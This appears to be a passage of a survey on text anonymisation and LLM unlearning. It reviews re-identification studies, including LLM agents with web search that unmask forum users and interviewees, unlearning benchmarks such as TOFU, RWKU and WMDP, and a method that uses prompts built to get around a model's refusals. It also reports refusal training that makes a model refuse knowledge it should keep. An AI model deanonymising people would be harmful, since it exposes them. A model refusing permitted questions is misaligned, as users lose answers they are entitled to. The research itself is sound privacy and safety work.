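The set of people a record could describe also depends on what the reader already knows. A neighbour who saw an ambulance outside a house in May has only a few people to consider. Even a large set can still reveal private information. If 50 records match a man and all 50 patients have HIV, anyone who knows that his record is among them learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

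### Several expressions for one person

Suppose Ruth Hale's clinic writes: "Ruth Hale began chemotherapy in May. The mayor missed two council meetings, and Tom's mother now works from home." A program that masks only "Ruth Hale" leaves "the mayor", which gives her role, and "Tom's mother", which identifies her through her son. A reader who realises that all three expressions refer to the same person learns that the mayor is having chemotherapy.

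Most tests of detectors score each mention separately. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) instead scores whether a program has hidden every mention of a person, place or date in a document. It uses 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe people's lives in much more varied ways than medical records do.

Twelve law students annotated the judgments. For each judgment, they received the name of a person to protect, marked every piece of personal information, and decided whether each piece was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave. They had to assume that a motivated reader could find anything on the web except the judgment itself. Without that exception the task would have been pointless, because the court publishes the judgments online and a reader could find the original by searching for a few phrases.

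The students labelled 4% of about 155,000 marked passages as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, and left the rest readable. They also recorded 5,689 links between different expressions for the same thing, such as "John Smith" and "Mr Smith". They did not link pronouns, because "he" reveals little except that the person is male. They linked only expressions that carry roughly the same information, so "Tom's mother" would probably count as a separate quasi-identifier.

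Pilán and colleagues count an item as protected only if a program masks every mention of it:

$$\text{entity recall} = \frac{\text{items with every mention masked}}{\text{items that the annotators masked}}$$

This is a much stricter standard than recall per mention, because a single missed mention counts as a failure.

They tested three tools: a general program for finding names and other entities, Microsoft's privacy tool Presidio, and Longformer, a language model they had trained on other judgments from the same collection.

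| Program | Direct identifiers fully masked | Quasi-identifiers fully masked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entity finder | 94% | 87% | 44% |
| Presidio | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| Presidio, also masking organisations | 46% | 80% | 54% |
| Longformer | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Presidio missed every court case number, which anyone can use to look up the applicant. This failure doesn't show in its ordinary recall of 71% for all identifiers, because quasi-identifiers are far more common than direct ones. The general program caught the case numbers only because it masked long numbers of any kind.

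Longformer performed worst on organisations, personal characteristics and miscellaneous details. People can describe a job or an event in many ways. One of the model's errors involved the phrase "deputy director in charge of credit cards".

The students also differed in how much they masked. Pilán and colleagues point out that several answers can be correct, because quasi-identifiers identify someone only in combination. In the piano tuner's note, deleting the town leaves about 100 women who fit the description and deleting the occupation leaves 1,000, so two editors could make different choices and both protect her.

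### Hospital patients in the newspaper

To show that a combination of details identifies someone, a researcher has to name the person and check that the name is correct. Sweeney (2013) did this in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, partly in response to critics who said there were few documented and verified cases.

Sweeney paid $50 for a file of 648,384 hospital stays in Washington State in 2011. It contained no names or street addresses, but gave each patient's sex, age in months, five-digit ZIP code, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney searched local newspapers for stories about people in hospital, most of them victims of road accidents or assaults. Excluding those treated in other states left 81 people. A public records service supplied birth dates and ZIP codes.

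Sweeney accepted a match only if exactly one hospital record fitted, which happened for 35 of the 81 people (43%). Another 21 people matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. Ten of the 35 matched records contained sensitive details that had little to do with the reported incident, such as drug dependency or venereal disease.

A journalist reached eight of the 35 people, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. That is good evidence, but the sample is small. If only 70% of the matches had been right, there would still have been about a 6% chance of all eight being correct. Sweeney also gave five difficult cases to a temporary office worker with no training in computing or medicine, who solved all five in two days by looking up more details online.

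Newspapers had reported unusually exact details about the 81 people behind the 43%, so the figure does not apply to all 648,384 hospital stays. It is more relevant to someone whose employer or neighbour already knows when and why they went to hospital. It also does not apply to records that meet Safe Harbor, which would have removed the month of discharge, the age in months and the last two digits of the ZIP code.

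### Swiss court rulings

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could name the people in anonymised rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court agreed to check a limited number of answers, because only its staff knew the real names. Out of 7,673 rulings from 2019, the models correctly identified one person.

Two small models trained on legal text made that identification. GPT-4 was tested on only the 50 most promising rulings and returned the answer that the person was not present in the text. It may therefore have failed as much because it was trained not to reveal personal details as because the rulings were well anonymised.

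Nyffenegger and colleagues also linked seven rulings to newspaper coverage by hand, using clues such as the case number or the length of the defendant's sentence. They collected about 100 articles for each ruling and mixed them with 1,000 unrelated ones. No single article identified the defendant, as in the mosaic argument that intelligence agencies make. GPT-4 could identify defendants when given a summary of the ruling and relevant passages selected by a search program.

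So at least some rulings contained enough clues for identification, but the models hadn't learned the outside facts needed to use them. Two earlier research teams had identified companies without large language models. One matched the drugs mentioned in rulings to public sources, and the other matched project numbers to a database of government contracts.

### Language models with web search

More recent experiments let a model search for the outside facts itself. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, account handles and personal links but keeping details such as employers, interests and demographics. A second model then searched the web for the person.

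It correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), gave 25 wrong names, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly lower the cost. They acknowledge that their targets were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to stay anonymous.

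Lermen and colleagues then tried a harder case, a set of interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, they chose 33 who had discussed their past research, and the model appeared to identify nine. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the answers, so they checked them by hand against academic profiles. They rejected two answers, which are not counted in the nine.

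In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, which also covered office workers and creative professionals. They verified matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. To test against known answers, they had a language model write 822 artificial interviews using public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. They redacted direct identifiers and blocked the forum from the search results. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones.

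The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of these artificial interviews. This rate is much higher than 3.4% partly because everyone in the interviews had a public web page about them. Three of the models could also identify 15% to 28% of the people without search, from what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li then tested several defences. After they masked named entities, such as places and organisations, at least one model could still identify the interviewee in 85.3% of a sample of interviews. The sample included only interviews whose subjects models had already identified, so the figure does not apply to interviews in general. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better and halved average accuracy, although several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

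A third defence, instructing the model to respect privacy, reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. As when a model's knowledge is suppressed, the system still had information that the user did not see.

Wrong guesses offer some protection because an attacker has to work out which of the suggested names are right. Wen and Li found that the models' own confidence ratings help with this. In the six strongest set-ups with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model rated as high-confidence.

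### The case against Safe Harbor

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that no list of identifiers can make medical notes anonymous, because a person's identity also affects the rest of the note. In their example, a hospital has removed the date of birth and ZIP code of a patient who "is pregnant and loves dressage". A reader can still infer from the pregnancy that she is an adult woman, and from her hobby that she probably lives in a wealthy area.

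They tested this with 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. After a program had removed the listed identifiers, they trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient: sex, borough, income level of the area, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. They then looked for patients in the hospital's database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. The chance of success is:

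$$P(\text{identified}) = P(\text{patient is in the matching group}) \times \frac{1}{\text{size of the group}}$$

For example, if the right patient is in the group 34% of the time and each group has 100 people, the attack succeeds 0.34% of the time. That was the best overall result in the experiment, about 37 times the 0.0091% that Jiang and colleagues got by always guessing the most common value of each fact.

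They also measured how well a model could tell which borough a patient lived in, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 83 with the original notes, 78 with the de-identified notes and 59 with the diagnosis alone. The last result supports their claim of a paradox, since the diagnosis gives some information about where a patient lives, but removing it would make the notes useless for most medical research.

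But predicting a patient's borough does not identify the patient. An attacker who named someone for every note would be right only 0.34% of the time, and the experiment gave no way to tell which names were correct. The attacker also had thousands of labelled notes from the same hospital and a complete list of its patients, which few outsiders could get. Some of the success may also have come from identifiers that the de-identification program missed.

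Other features of the experiment could make the figure too low. The language model had only 110 million weights and could not search the web, and the attacker chose at random within each group. A reader who knew that one of the 100 people owned a horse would have a much better chance of choosing correctly.

### Replacing names with invented ones

One defence against names that detectors miss is to make them hard to spot. *Automatic end-to-end De-identification* (2019) describes de-identification as finding the identifiers and then replacing them with suitable surrogates. If the surrogates are realistic, a reader can't easily tell a missed name from an invented one.

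Suppose a hospital's notes contain 1,000 names and a detector finds 950. If the hospital blacks those out, a reader sees the other 50 and knows that all of them are real. If the hospital replaces the 950 with invented names, a method researchers call "hiding in plain sight", the reader sees 1,000 names, of which only 5% are real.

Replacing names with surrogates works best against a reader who has no particular person in mind. Someone looking for Ruth Hale can still search for her name, and if it is unusual, a match is probably her real name rather than a surrogate. She also remains identifiable as "the mayor of Arden" unless the program replaces her job and town too.

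Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, tested a program that uses surrogates on 500 artificial Greek hospital notes. It removed 98.5% of direct identifiers and 93.4% of quasi-identifiers, but left at least one item it should have removed in 42% of the notes. Most of these items were parts of the hospital's name or address. Rorris and colleagues note that Safe Harbor does not require their removal. Palacios and colleagues disagree about specialist hospitals.

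Surrogates can also hide mistakes. The program altered 190 of 6,747 medical terms that it should have kept, and 143 of these were drug names or conditions named after people. Someone reading the result might see an invented surname in place of a disease name and not notice the error, whereas a black box would have shown that a word was missing.

Replacing details with invented ones creates a bigger problem. The false details in Wen and Li's experiment protected people better than masking did, but a researcher can't use a medical record with a false occupation to study diseases caused by work. Pilán and colleagues therefore recommend replacing details only with broader terms that remain true. An editor may change "bronchitis" to "respiratory disease", but not to another illness.

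### How much the measured risk matters

Defenders of current practice can point out that researchers who did not select easy targets succeeded with only 43 of 1,250 interviews and one of 7,673 rulings. Overstating the danger also has drawbacks. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that German courts published barely 1% of their rulings in 2021, possibly in part because they feared liability for poor anonymisation. Yogarajan and colleagues note that Safe Harbor already removes geographical detail that health researchers need, and that its legal status reduces hospitals' liability.

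A few people can still face a high risk when the average is low. If an attack identifies 34 of 10,000 patients, every patient might face a risk of 0.34%, or 34 people with rare conditions might be certain to be found while everyone else is safe. The average is also a poor guide to the danger from someone who already knows part of the answer, as in Washington State.

The risk of identification can also rise after publication. The Swiss experiment used models without web search, so its result would be weak support for publishing the same rulings today. A court can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. This favours expert determination with an end date over a fixed list, but even an expert has to guess what future tools can do.

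### Where a secret ends

Editors can at least count the people in an anonymity set, but Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that much private information has no fixed boundary. They were writing about the text that developers use to train language models, and they challenged the assumption that one can specify, recognise and remove private information.

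In the main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of her children and later tells Charlie that she is getting divorced. Deleting Alice's messages leaves both of Bob's. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves Bob's message to Charlie, in a conversation that Alice never joined.

Someone could delete that message too, but it is unclear where to stop. Bob's question about custody never mentions a divorce, but a reader who knows why parents discuss custody could infer one. A later message might describe Alice as "single". Brown and colleagues ask whether these references are also part of the secret, and see no general rule for deciding. Even a Social Security number, which has a fixed format, can appear in words, as in "the first 2 digits are two two".

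Whether something is private also depends on who shares it with whom. Bob may tell a crisis counsellor about his mental health, and the counsellor may tell the emergency services if Bob is in danger, but publishing the same words would violate his privacy. Information doesn't stop being private once a certain number of people know it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for a year before publication. Their findings then became public, but the identity of their source had to stay secret.

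The same problem affects *differential privacy*, a mathematical method that limits how much one record can influence a trained model. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, the training procedure *A* must satisfy:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Here *S* is any set of possible trained models, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. The method works without identifying the sensitive records, but someone has to decide what counts as a record. If each message is a record and Alice's divorce appears in *k* messages, the limit on the increase loosens to a factor of e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 300 messages, that factor is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is no protection in practice.

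Brown and colleagues thought the algorithms of 2022 couldn't infer a divorce from a question about custody. Current models can make that kind of inference, so they could also flag Bob's question for removal. But even a better model can't recover context that is missing from the text, such as a promise between friends, or determine what will become sensitive later. The law students who annotated court judgments also differed in their annotations, which suggests that careful people can disagree about what to remove.

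Brown and colleagues accept that removal lists work for well-defined details in a standard format, such as phone numbers written as digits, but they object to calling the result private. They propose training language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. That would exclude Bob's messages, but people also publish other people's secrets, so a developer would still have to decide whether Alice had agreed to a public post about her divorce.

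## Is the target for a model a person, a topic or a dangerous capability?

Nobody could say exactly which messages revealed Alice's divorce. A developer who wants to remove a secret from a trained model faces the same uncertainty, but still has to supply texts that represent it. Some targets are much harder to represent with texts than others.

Qiu and colleagues divide requests into two kinds. Some ask a model to forget particular texts, and others ask it to forget everything about an entity, which may be concrete, such as a person or a book, or abstract, such as a bias or a capability. Developers usually turn the second kind of request into the first by collecting or writing texts about the entity. A finer division into four shows what gets lost on the way:

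| Target | Example | Usual forget set | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | "Ruth Hale began chemotherapy in May" | that sentence | rewordings and implications |
| A person or other entity | everything about Ruth Hale | questions and answers about her | facts that nobody listed |
| A topic | Harry Potter | passages from the novels | reviews, summaries and fan sites |
| A hazardous capability | helping someone make a biological weapon | research papers on related subjects | skills that no paper spells out |

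### A statement and its equivalents

A single statement is the easiest target to write down. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) represents each target as a prompt and the answer the model should forget, such as "Ruth Hale's treatment" and "chemotherapy". Its method receives only these pairs, with no examples of what the model should keep.

*From Domains to Instances* formally defines the gap between such a list and the "ideal" forget set. If *D* is the training data and *q* is the statement, the "real" set contains only the copies of *q* in the data, and the ideal one adds everything equivalent in meaning:

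$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D \mid x = q\}$$

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D \mid x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\}$$

The sign ~ means that two texts carry the same information. Read literally, the second formula leaves out a paraphrase already in the training data, such as a local newspaper's version of the sentence about Ruth Hale. But according to the accompanying explanation, paraphrases belong in the ideal set wherever they appear.

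Logical implications are harder to classify. *From Domains to Instances* counts them as equivalents, but an implication can contain less information than the original. The sentence about Ruth Hale implies that she was ill that spring, that somebody began chemotherapy in May, and that chemotherapy exists. A developer has to decide which of these to remove, and the formula doesn't help. It also compares texts one at a time, so it doesn't cover conclusions that follow only from two texts together.

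Developers can aim for the ideal set but can't collect it, and researchers still use a model retrained without the real set as their standard. *LACUNA* (2026) separately requires that forgetting extend to similar prompts the model has not seen.

Even a sentence contains words unrelated to the target, so *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) separates the words that express the target knowledge, such as "chemotherapy" and "May", from ordinary English such as "began" and "in".

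### People, invented and famous

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU*, one of the most widely used tests of unlearning, with a request like Ruth Hale's in mind. They imagined a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and doesn't want chatbots to answer questions about them. Researchers can't be sure they have found every mention of a real person in the training data, so Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, prizes and parents' jobs. They taught a model all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

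Three further sets of questions marked the boundary, each further from the target: the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. None of the four unlearning methods tested worked well. It was hard to make a model forget some of the invented authors without harming what it knew about the others.

TOFU's forget set is complete because its makers controlled everything the model learned about these people. For a real person, no complete list of what a model has learned exists. TOFU's fixed format is another weakness. *From Domains to Instances* reports that models trained to forget the TOFU pairs can still answer reworded questions, and attributes this to the format, which it says encourages models to suppress particular wording while keeping the fact. TOFU is still popular, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning.

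As a correction, *From Domains to Instances* has the model rewrite each statement in several styles and adds the rewritten versions to the forget set. With two authors to forget, this raised one unlearning method's forgetting score from 0.08 to 0.92, where a higher score means a closer match to a model that never learned about those authors. The other four methods gained only 0.02 to 0.13.

*RWKU* (2024) uses 200 real, famous people instead, because most language models already contain knowledge about them. It tests forgetting with 13,131 questions and prompts, more than half of which are designed to trick the model into revealing that knowledge. Another 11,379 cover neighbouring subjects that the model should remember. Maini and colleagues had avoided famous people because they doubted that forgetting a former US president has a definite meaning when so many documents mention one, and because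 they thought public figures had less need to be forgotten. Their objection is reasonable for privacy requests, but their benchmark of invented authors doesn't test whether a method can remove knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of scattered sources.

A forget set can endanger the person who asks for removal, because they may have to hand over the details they want to hide. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Anchors to Supervision* that these details could leak. A malicious user could also submit someone else's details, or texts designed to damage the model. The researchers propose that users supply only a name or a one-line description.

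Their program queries the model about the person many times, keeps the items that recur, then queries it about those. It then generates questions whose answer is the person, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014 for Taylor Swift. To mark the boundary, it also generates questions whose answer is somebody connected with the person, such as Ed Sheeran.

In RWKU's tests, one unlearning method used with this forget set cut the model's score on the target people from 0.68 to 0.33. With questions based on Wikipedia, the score fell only to 0.64. But the first edit also lowered the model's score on neighbouring subjects, which the boundary questions had marked for preservation, from 0.69 to 0.40, and its score on a general trivia test from 0.41 to 0.17. A gentler method kept the neighbours at 0.64 but left the targets at 0.54.

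### Facts the model knows and facts it never learned

Ruth Hale can list what she wants a model to forget, but she can't see what it has learned, so she might omit something it has learned or include something it hasn't. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies both mistakes.

They used 20 of TOFU's invented authors and taught a model ten question-and-answer pairs about each. In one run, they tried to make it forget five of the ten. In another, they added five pairs that the model had never seen. Both runs used gradient ascent without a retain set. The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to correct answers:

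| Questions | Before | Five known pairs in the forget set | Five unknown pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the model's knowledge of the omitted facts about the target authors declined only slightly more than its knowledge about other authors. The decline was therefore mostly general damage, and forgetting five facts about a person did not spread to the rest of what the model knew about them. Adding the unknown facts barely improved the intended forgetting but did much more harm to everything else.

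Kim and colleagues explain both results with an approximation for the effect of one training step:

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta \, \langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

Here *L(D)* is the model's loss on a set of questions *D*, and η is the step size. The gradient *g* of a set is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that set fastest. The angle brackets measure how closely the gradient of the forget set, *g_F*, aligns with the gradient of *D*. If the two overlap, a step aimed at the forget set also makes the model worse on *D*. The gradient for the requested facts had about as little overlap with the gradient for the omitted facts as with the gradient for other authors. The gradient for the unknown facts overlapped strongly with the gradient for other authors, since the model had no specific memory of the unknown facts to erase.

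Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who can't inspect the training data get the forget set from the model itself. Their program asks the model about a person, splits the reply into single claims and asks follow-up questions, such as when a book came out. It then drops any claim that the model doesn't repeat consistently. A false claim stays on the list if the model makes it every time, because users would still see it.

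This produced 300 questions for the 20 authors, covering 38% of the 400 facts the model had been taught. A forget set in the style of RWKU was 13 times as large but covered only 16%. The true coverage is probably higher in both cases, since a fact counted only if a single question captured all of it. For more than half of the facts that Kim and colleagues' program missed, the list contained part of the answer.

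With gradient ascent, the matched forget set did less damage than the RWKU-style set. Both lowered the probability of correct answers about the targets to just under 0.4, but the probability for other authors was 0.62 with the matched set and 0.37 with the RWKU-style set. On the first ten famous people in RWKU, the matched set brought only tiny gains for two of three unlearning methods. The exception was training the model to refuse, which had no effect on plain questions about the targets with the RWKU-style set but lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.37 with the matched set. The matched set also lowered the score on similar questions about neighbouring subjects, from 0.52 to 0.49.

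A list made by asking the model can include only what the model outputs. The list is precise enough to avoid some damage, but its recall is still low, and it may miss a person's most sensitive details.

### Topics and machine-written textbooks

With a topic, even the idea of a complete list of facts stops being useful. *From Domains to Instances* defines the real forget set for a topic as all training texts that a function φ assigns to it:

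$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D \mid \varphi(x) = \text{topic}\}$$

The definition relies on the function, which is a detector, to make the difficult decision. It also gives each text exactly one topic, but a newspaper article about tourists visiting a village where a Harry Potter film was shot could belong under fiction, film or travel.

Harry Potter became a standard test after Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove the fictional world from a model in 2023. Maini and colleagues cite later work that found some of the knowledge had survived. Researchers have since often used passages from the novels as the forget set. These passages are convenient, but models also learn about Harry Potter from reviews, encyclopedias and readers' discussions.

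Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the passages with a machine-written textbook, as they also did for biosecurity. GPT-4o-mini divided the topic into 10 subtopics. For each subtopic, it wrote 20 points for each of four audiences, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. It then wrote five chapters on each of the 800 points, and the 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

For Harry Potter, the textbook worked better than the novels in all six combinations of two models and three unlearning methods, on a score that weighs forgetting against general ability. In one case, unlearning with the textbook cut a Llama 3 model's accuracy on Harry Potter questions from 76% to 26%, close to guessing, and left its school mathematics score almost unchanged at 73%. Unlearning with passages from the novels left Harry Potter accuracy at 37% and cut the mathematics score to 21%. A likely reason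 is that a textbook states facts about the story directly, while a page of a novel is mostly ordinary narrative English.

The textbook did worse at representing hazardous biology. The expert-made forget set worked better in five of the six combinations, even though the two sets had produced equal forgetting in the earlier Mistral example. On Llama 3 with the same method, the expert set cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 71% to 28%, while the textbook cut it only to 49%. A general-purpose model can describe the plot of a famous novel, but it may not be able to identify which parts of biology worry specialists. The instruction was also vague, because "biosecurity" can refer to the threat from dangerous organisms or to the work of protecting people from it.

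*From Domains to Instances* instead has the model that will be edited write its own forget set. For a topic, the model first lists concepts or characters and writes about them. The method then uses prompts designed to get around the model's refusals, and collects questions that the model answers with unusual confidence. It stops when new texts add little variety.

For hazardous biology, the set of text written by the model gave the best result with one common unlearning method on Llama 3. Accuracy fell from 71% to 27%, compared with 28% for the expert set, and general knowledge fell by one percentage point instead of five. In cybersecurity, the expert set was slightly better, reducing accuracy to 26% compared with 29%. *From Domains to Instances* attributes this to the model knowing less about cybersecurity and so writing worse text about it.

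For Harry Potter, the model's own texts were half as long as the passages from the novels and usually did less damage to other knowledge. But even with this better description of the target, the edits were not precise. The best result scored only 21 on material that the model was supposed to keep, while a retrained model scored 74.5.

Such comparisons also depend on how strongly each researcher applies the edit. Zhu and colleagues and *From Domains to Instances* both tested a machine-written biosecurity textbook on Llama 3 with the same unlearning method. Zhu and colleagues reported 49% accuracy on hazardous biology and 60% on general knowledge, while *From Domains to Instances* reported 33% and 45%. Zhu and colleagues' edit was gentler, so a difference of a few points between two forget sets may come from the settings.

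### Hazardous capabilities

The best-known attempt to specify a dangerous capability is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone attack with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but they couldn't publish an exact list of it because the list would help attackers too.

Li, Pan and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. In biology, the lowest is general biology, which they want to keep, the middle is expert-level virology, and the highest is bioweapons. The published questions cover only the middle level. They expect that a model without this knowledge will also lack most of the highest level. The questions therefore concern precursors, neighbours and components of the real target.

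Specialists first described how attacks could proceed, then wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on subjects an attacker would need to understand. The work cost more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Intelligence agencies similarly turn a judgement about harm into a classification guide that other people can apply.

The questions are the test, and the forget set is separate. For biology, it consists of research papers that the specialists had used to write the questions, and for cybersecurity, of relevant passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The first version of the unlearning method also took keywords from the descriptions of attacks, such as "bioterrorism". For each keyword, it compared the model's internal state *M*, the numbers that the model computes as it reads, after two prompts:

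$$h = M(\text{“You are a novice at bioterrorism”}) - M(\text{“You are an expert at bioterrorism”})$$

Training then pushed the model's state in the direction *h* whenever the model read a text from the forget set, so that it would process the text more like a novice. The later version, RMU, uses a random direction, as Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) explain in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. Without the keywords, only the choice of texts specifies what to remove.

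The first version cut the biology score of a model called Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy *a* gives:

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this estimate, the model's knowledge of the answers fell from 54% to 6%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, and Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it lost introductory material in both fields.

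They trace this loss to the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles and so didn't mark the boundary between ordinary and dangerous virology. They had prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts, which would have marked the boundary most clearly, but left them out because their method worked better when the texts to keep were very different from those to forget. They published these sets for later researchers to use.

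Two years later, Atil and colleagues still paired the WMDP forget sets with Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) explains that researchers use an approximate retain set because storage, privacy and access limits often prevent them from using the complete one.

Li, Pan and colleagues also checked whether their published questions were a fair substitute for the most dangerous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the published ones, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that removing the middle level also removes more sensitive facts, at least those that a multiple-choice question can test.

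### Why a capability is more than a list of facts

A dangerous capability combines knowledge of facts, the ability to follow procedures and the judgement to work out what has gone wrong. A forget set of research papers represents the facts better than the procedures or judgement, and multiple-choice questions also mainly test facts.

Judgement is the hardest part to put into a forget set. Li, Pan and colleagues warn that an AI assistant could help an attacker troubleshoot, or work out why a step failed. A model might do this by reasoning from ordinary biology, even if no paper contains the answer. They also point out that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps. Conversely, a model with a low score may have lost the facts but kept the reasoning, and a user could supply some of the facts by pasting a paper into the prompt.

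Kim and colleagues say their method of drawing forget sets from the model's own answers covers facts about entities and would need to be extended to cover procedures and long narratives.

Dangerous knowledge also needs a different edit from bad behaviour, although Qiu and colleagues put capabilities and biases in the same category. Atil and colleagues found that an edit designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2% to 3%, while one designed for toxic language, which changed the model at several depths, reduced it by 6% to 24%. A forget set of insults has to represent a general way of speaking, because a tendency to insult people is not a fact that can be retrieved from the model.

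### Drawing the line broadly or narrowly

Much of the middle level in WMDP is legitimate science. Li, Pan and colleagues set the boundary broadly in some places and narrowly in others, for reasons that support both sides of the argument.

They drew the line broadly for viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use to carry genes into a patient's cells. They acknowledge the medical benefits, but think that the general public gains little from detailed information about vectors and that wide access could be harmful. A broad line also helps cover dangerous facts that nobody can safely list. Removing only a dangerous fact achieves little if the model can derive it from its precursors, and the results on the withheld questions suggest that removing related material also reduces the model's knowledge of the fact itself.

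They mostly left defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, out of their questions, because a model that forgot it could no longer help people work safely. They wrote questions about chemistry but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

Attack and defence are hard to separate in cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues included "penetration testing" among their keywords, but companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The researchers accept that removing such knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

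Some of the material is easy to find, which also supports the case for a narrow line. Li, Pan and colleagues write that parts of their biology questions mostly cover what an unskilled person could readily find online. That made the questions safer to publish, but removing those facts from a model also keeps less from an attacker. Defenders of a broad line can reply that a model saves the attacker the work of finding and connecting the facts. The WMDP results don't show how much that help is worth, because they measure what a model can answer, not what a person can do with the answers.

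Both sides should want to avoid the sharp drop in introductory virology performance. Even for someone who favours removing a broad range of knowledge, a model is no safer because it can't answer a first-year student's question. The drop came from an imprecise edit and a retain set with too little biology, so it isn't evidence that the experts chose the wrong subjects.

Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving the public the edited model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. Developers could then remove more knowledge from the public model while hindering science less, but someone would have to decide whom to approve, and a student who is not yet a professional might be refused. The approach also works only while the developer controls access, since anyone who can download the original model can use it without approval.

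## Does removal reach every way of saying the same thing, and stop there?

A developer who wants a model to forget Ruth Hale's chemotherapy has to write the fact in some form, perhaps as an English question and answer. Users may later ask about it in a multiple-choice quiz, in Bengali or with a photograph of her. In several experiments since 2025, researchers have trained models to forget facts in one form and then tested whether the models still knew them in others. The forgetting usually carries over only in part, and the training often damages other knowledge.

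### Other question formats

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on facts about 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King. They used four formats: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, and questions whose answers the model had to spell out one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the spelling questions covered the same facts as the plain questions.

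Two of their four unlearning methods train on ordinary text about the person. These are gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable method that also makes the target text less likely. The other two train on questions. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know", and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer such a reply to the correct answer. The table shows how far each method lowered the probability of the correct answer on Llama 3, as a share of the original probability:

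| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

The multiple-choice column somewhat understates the forgetting, because a model can still get some answers right by guessing. If each question had four options, gradient ascent removed about 31% of the model's advantage over guessing, still well below the 49% for the same facts in fill-in-the-blank form.

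Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to what the training suppresses. Gradient ascent makes "1947" less likely after text about King's birth, but it doesn't make the letter "A" less likely, so the model can still use what it knows about King to choose option A. A spelled-out answer also consists of different tokens from the ordinary word. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse a certain kind of question, so the effect fades as the format changes. The model also refuses too much in the familiar format. On plain questions about knowledge it should have kept, the probability of a correct answer fell by 48%, compared with 5% on multiple-choice questions.

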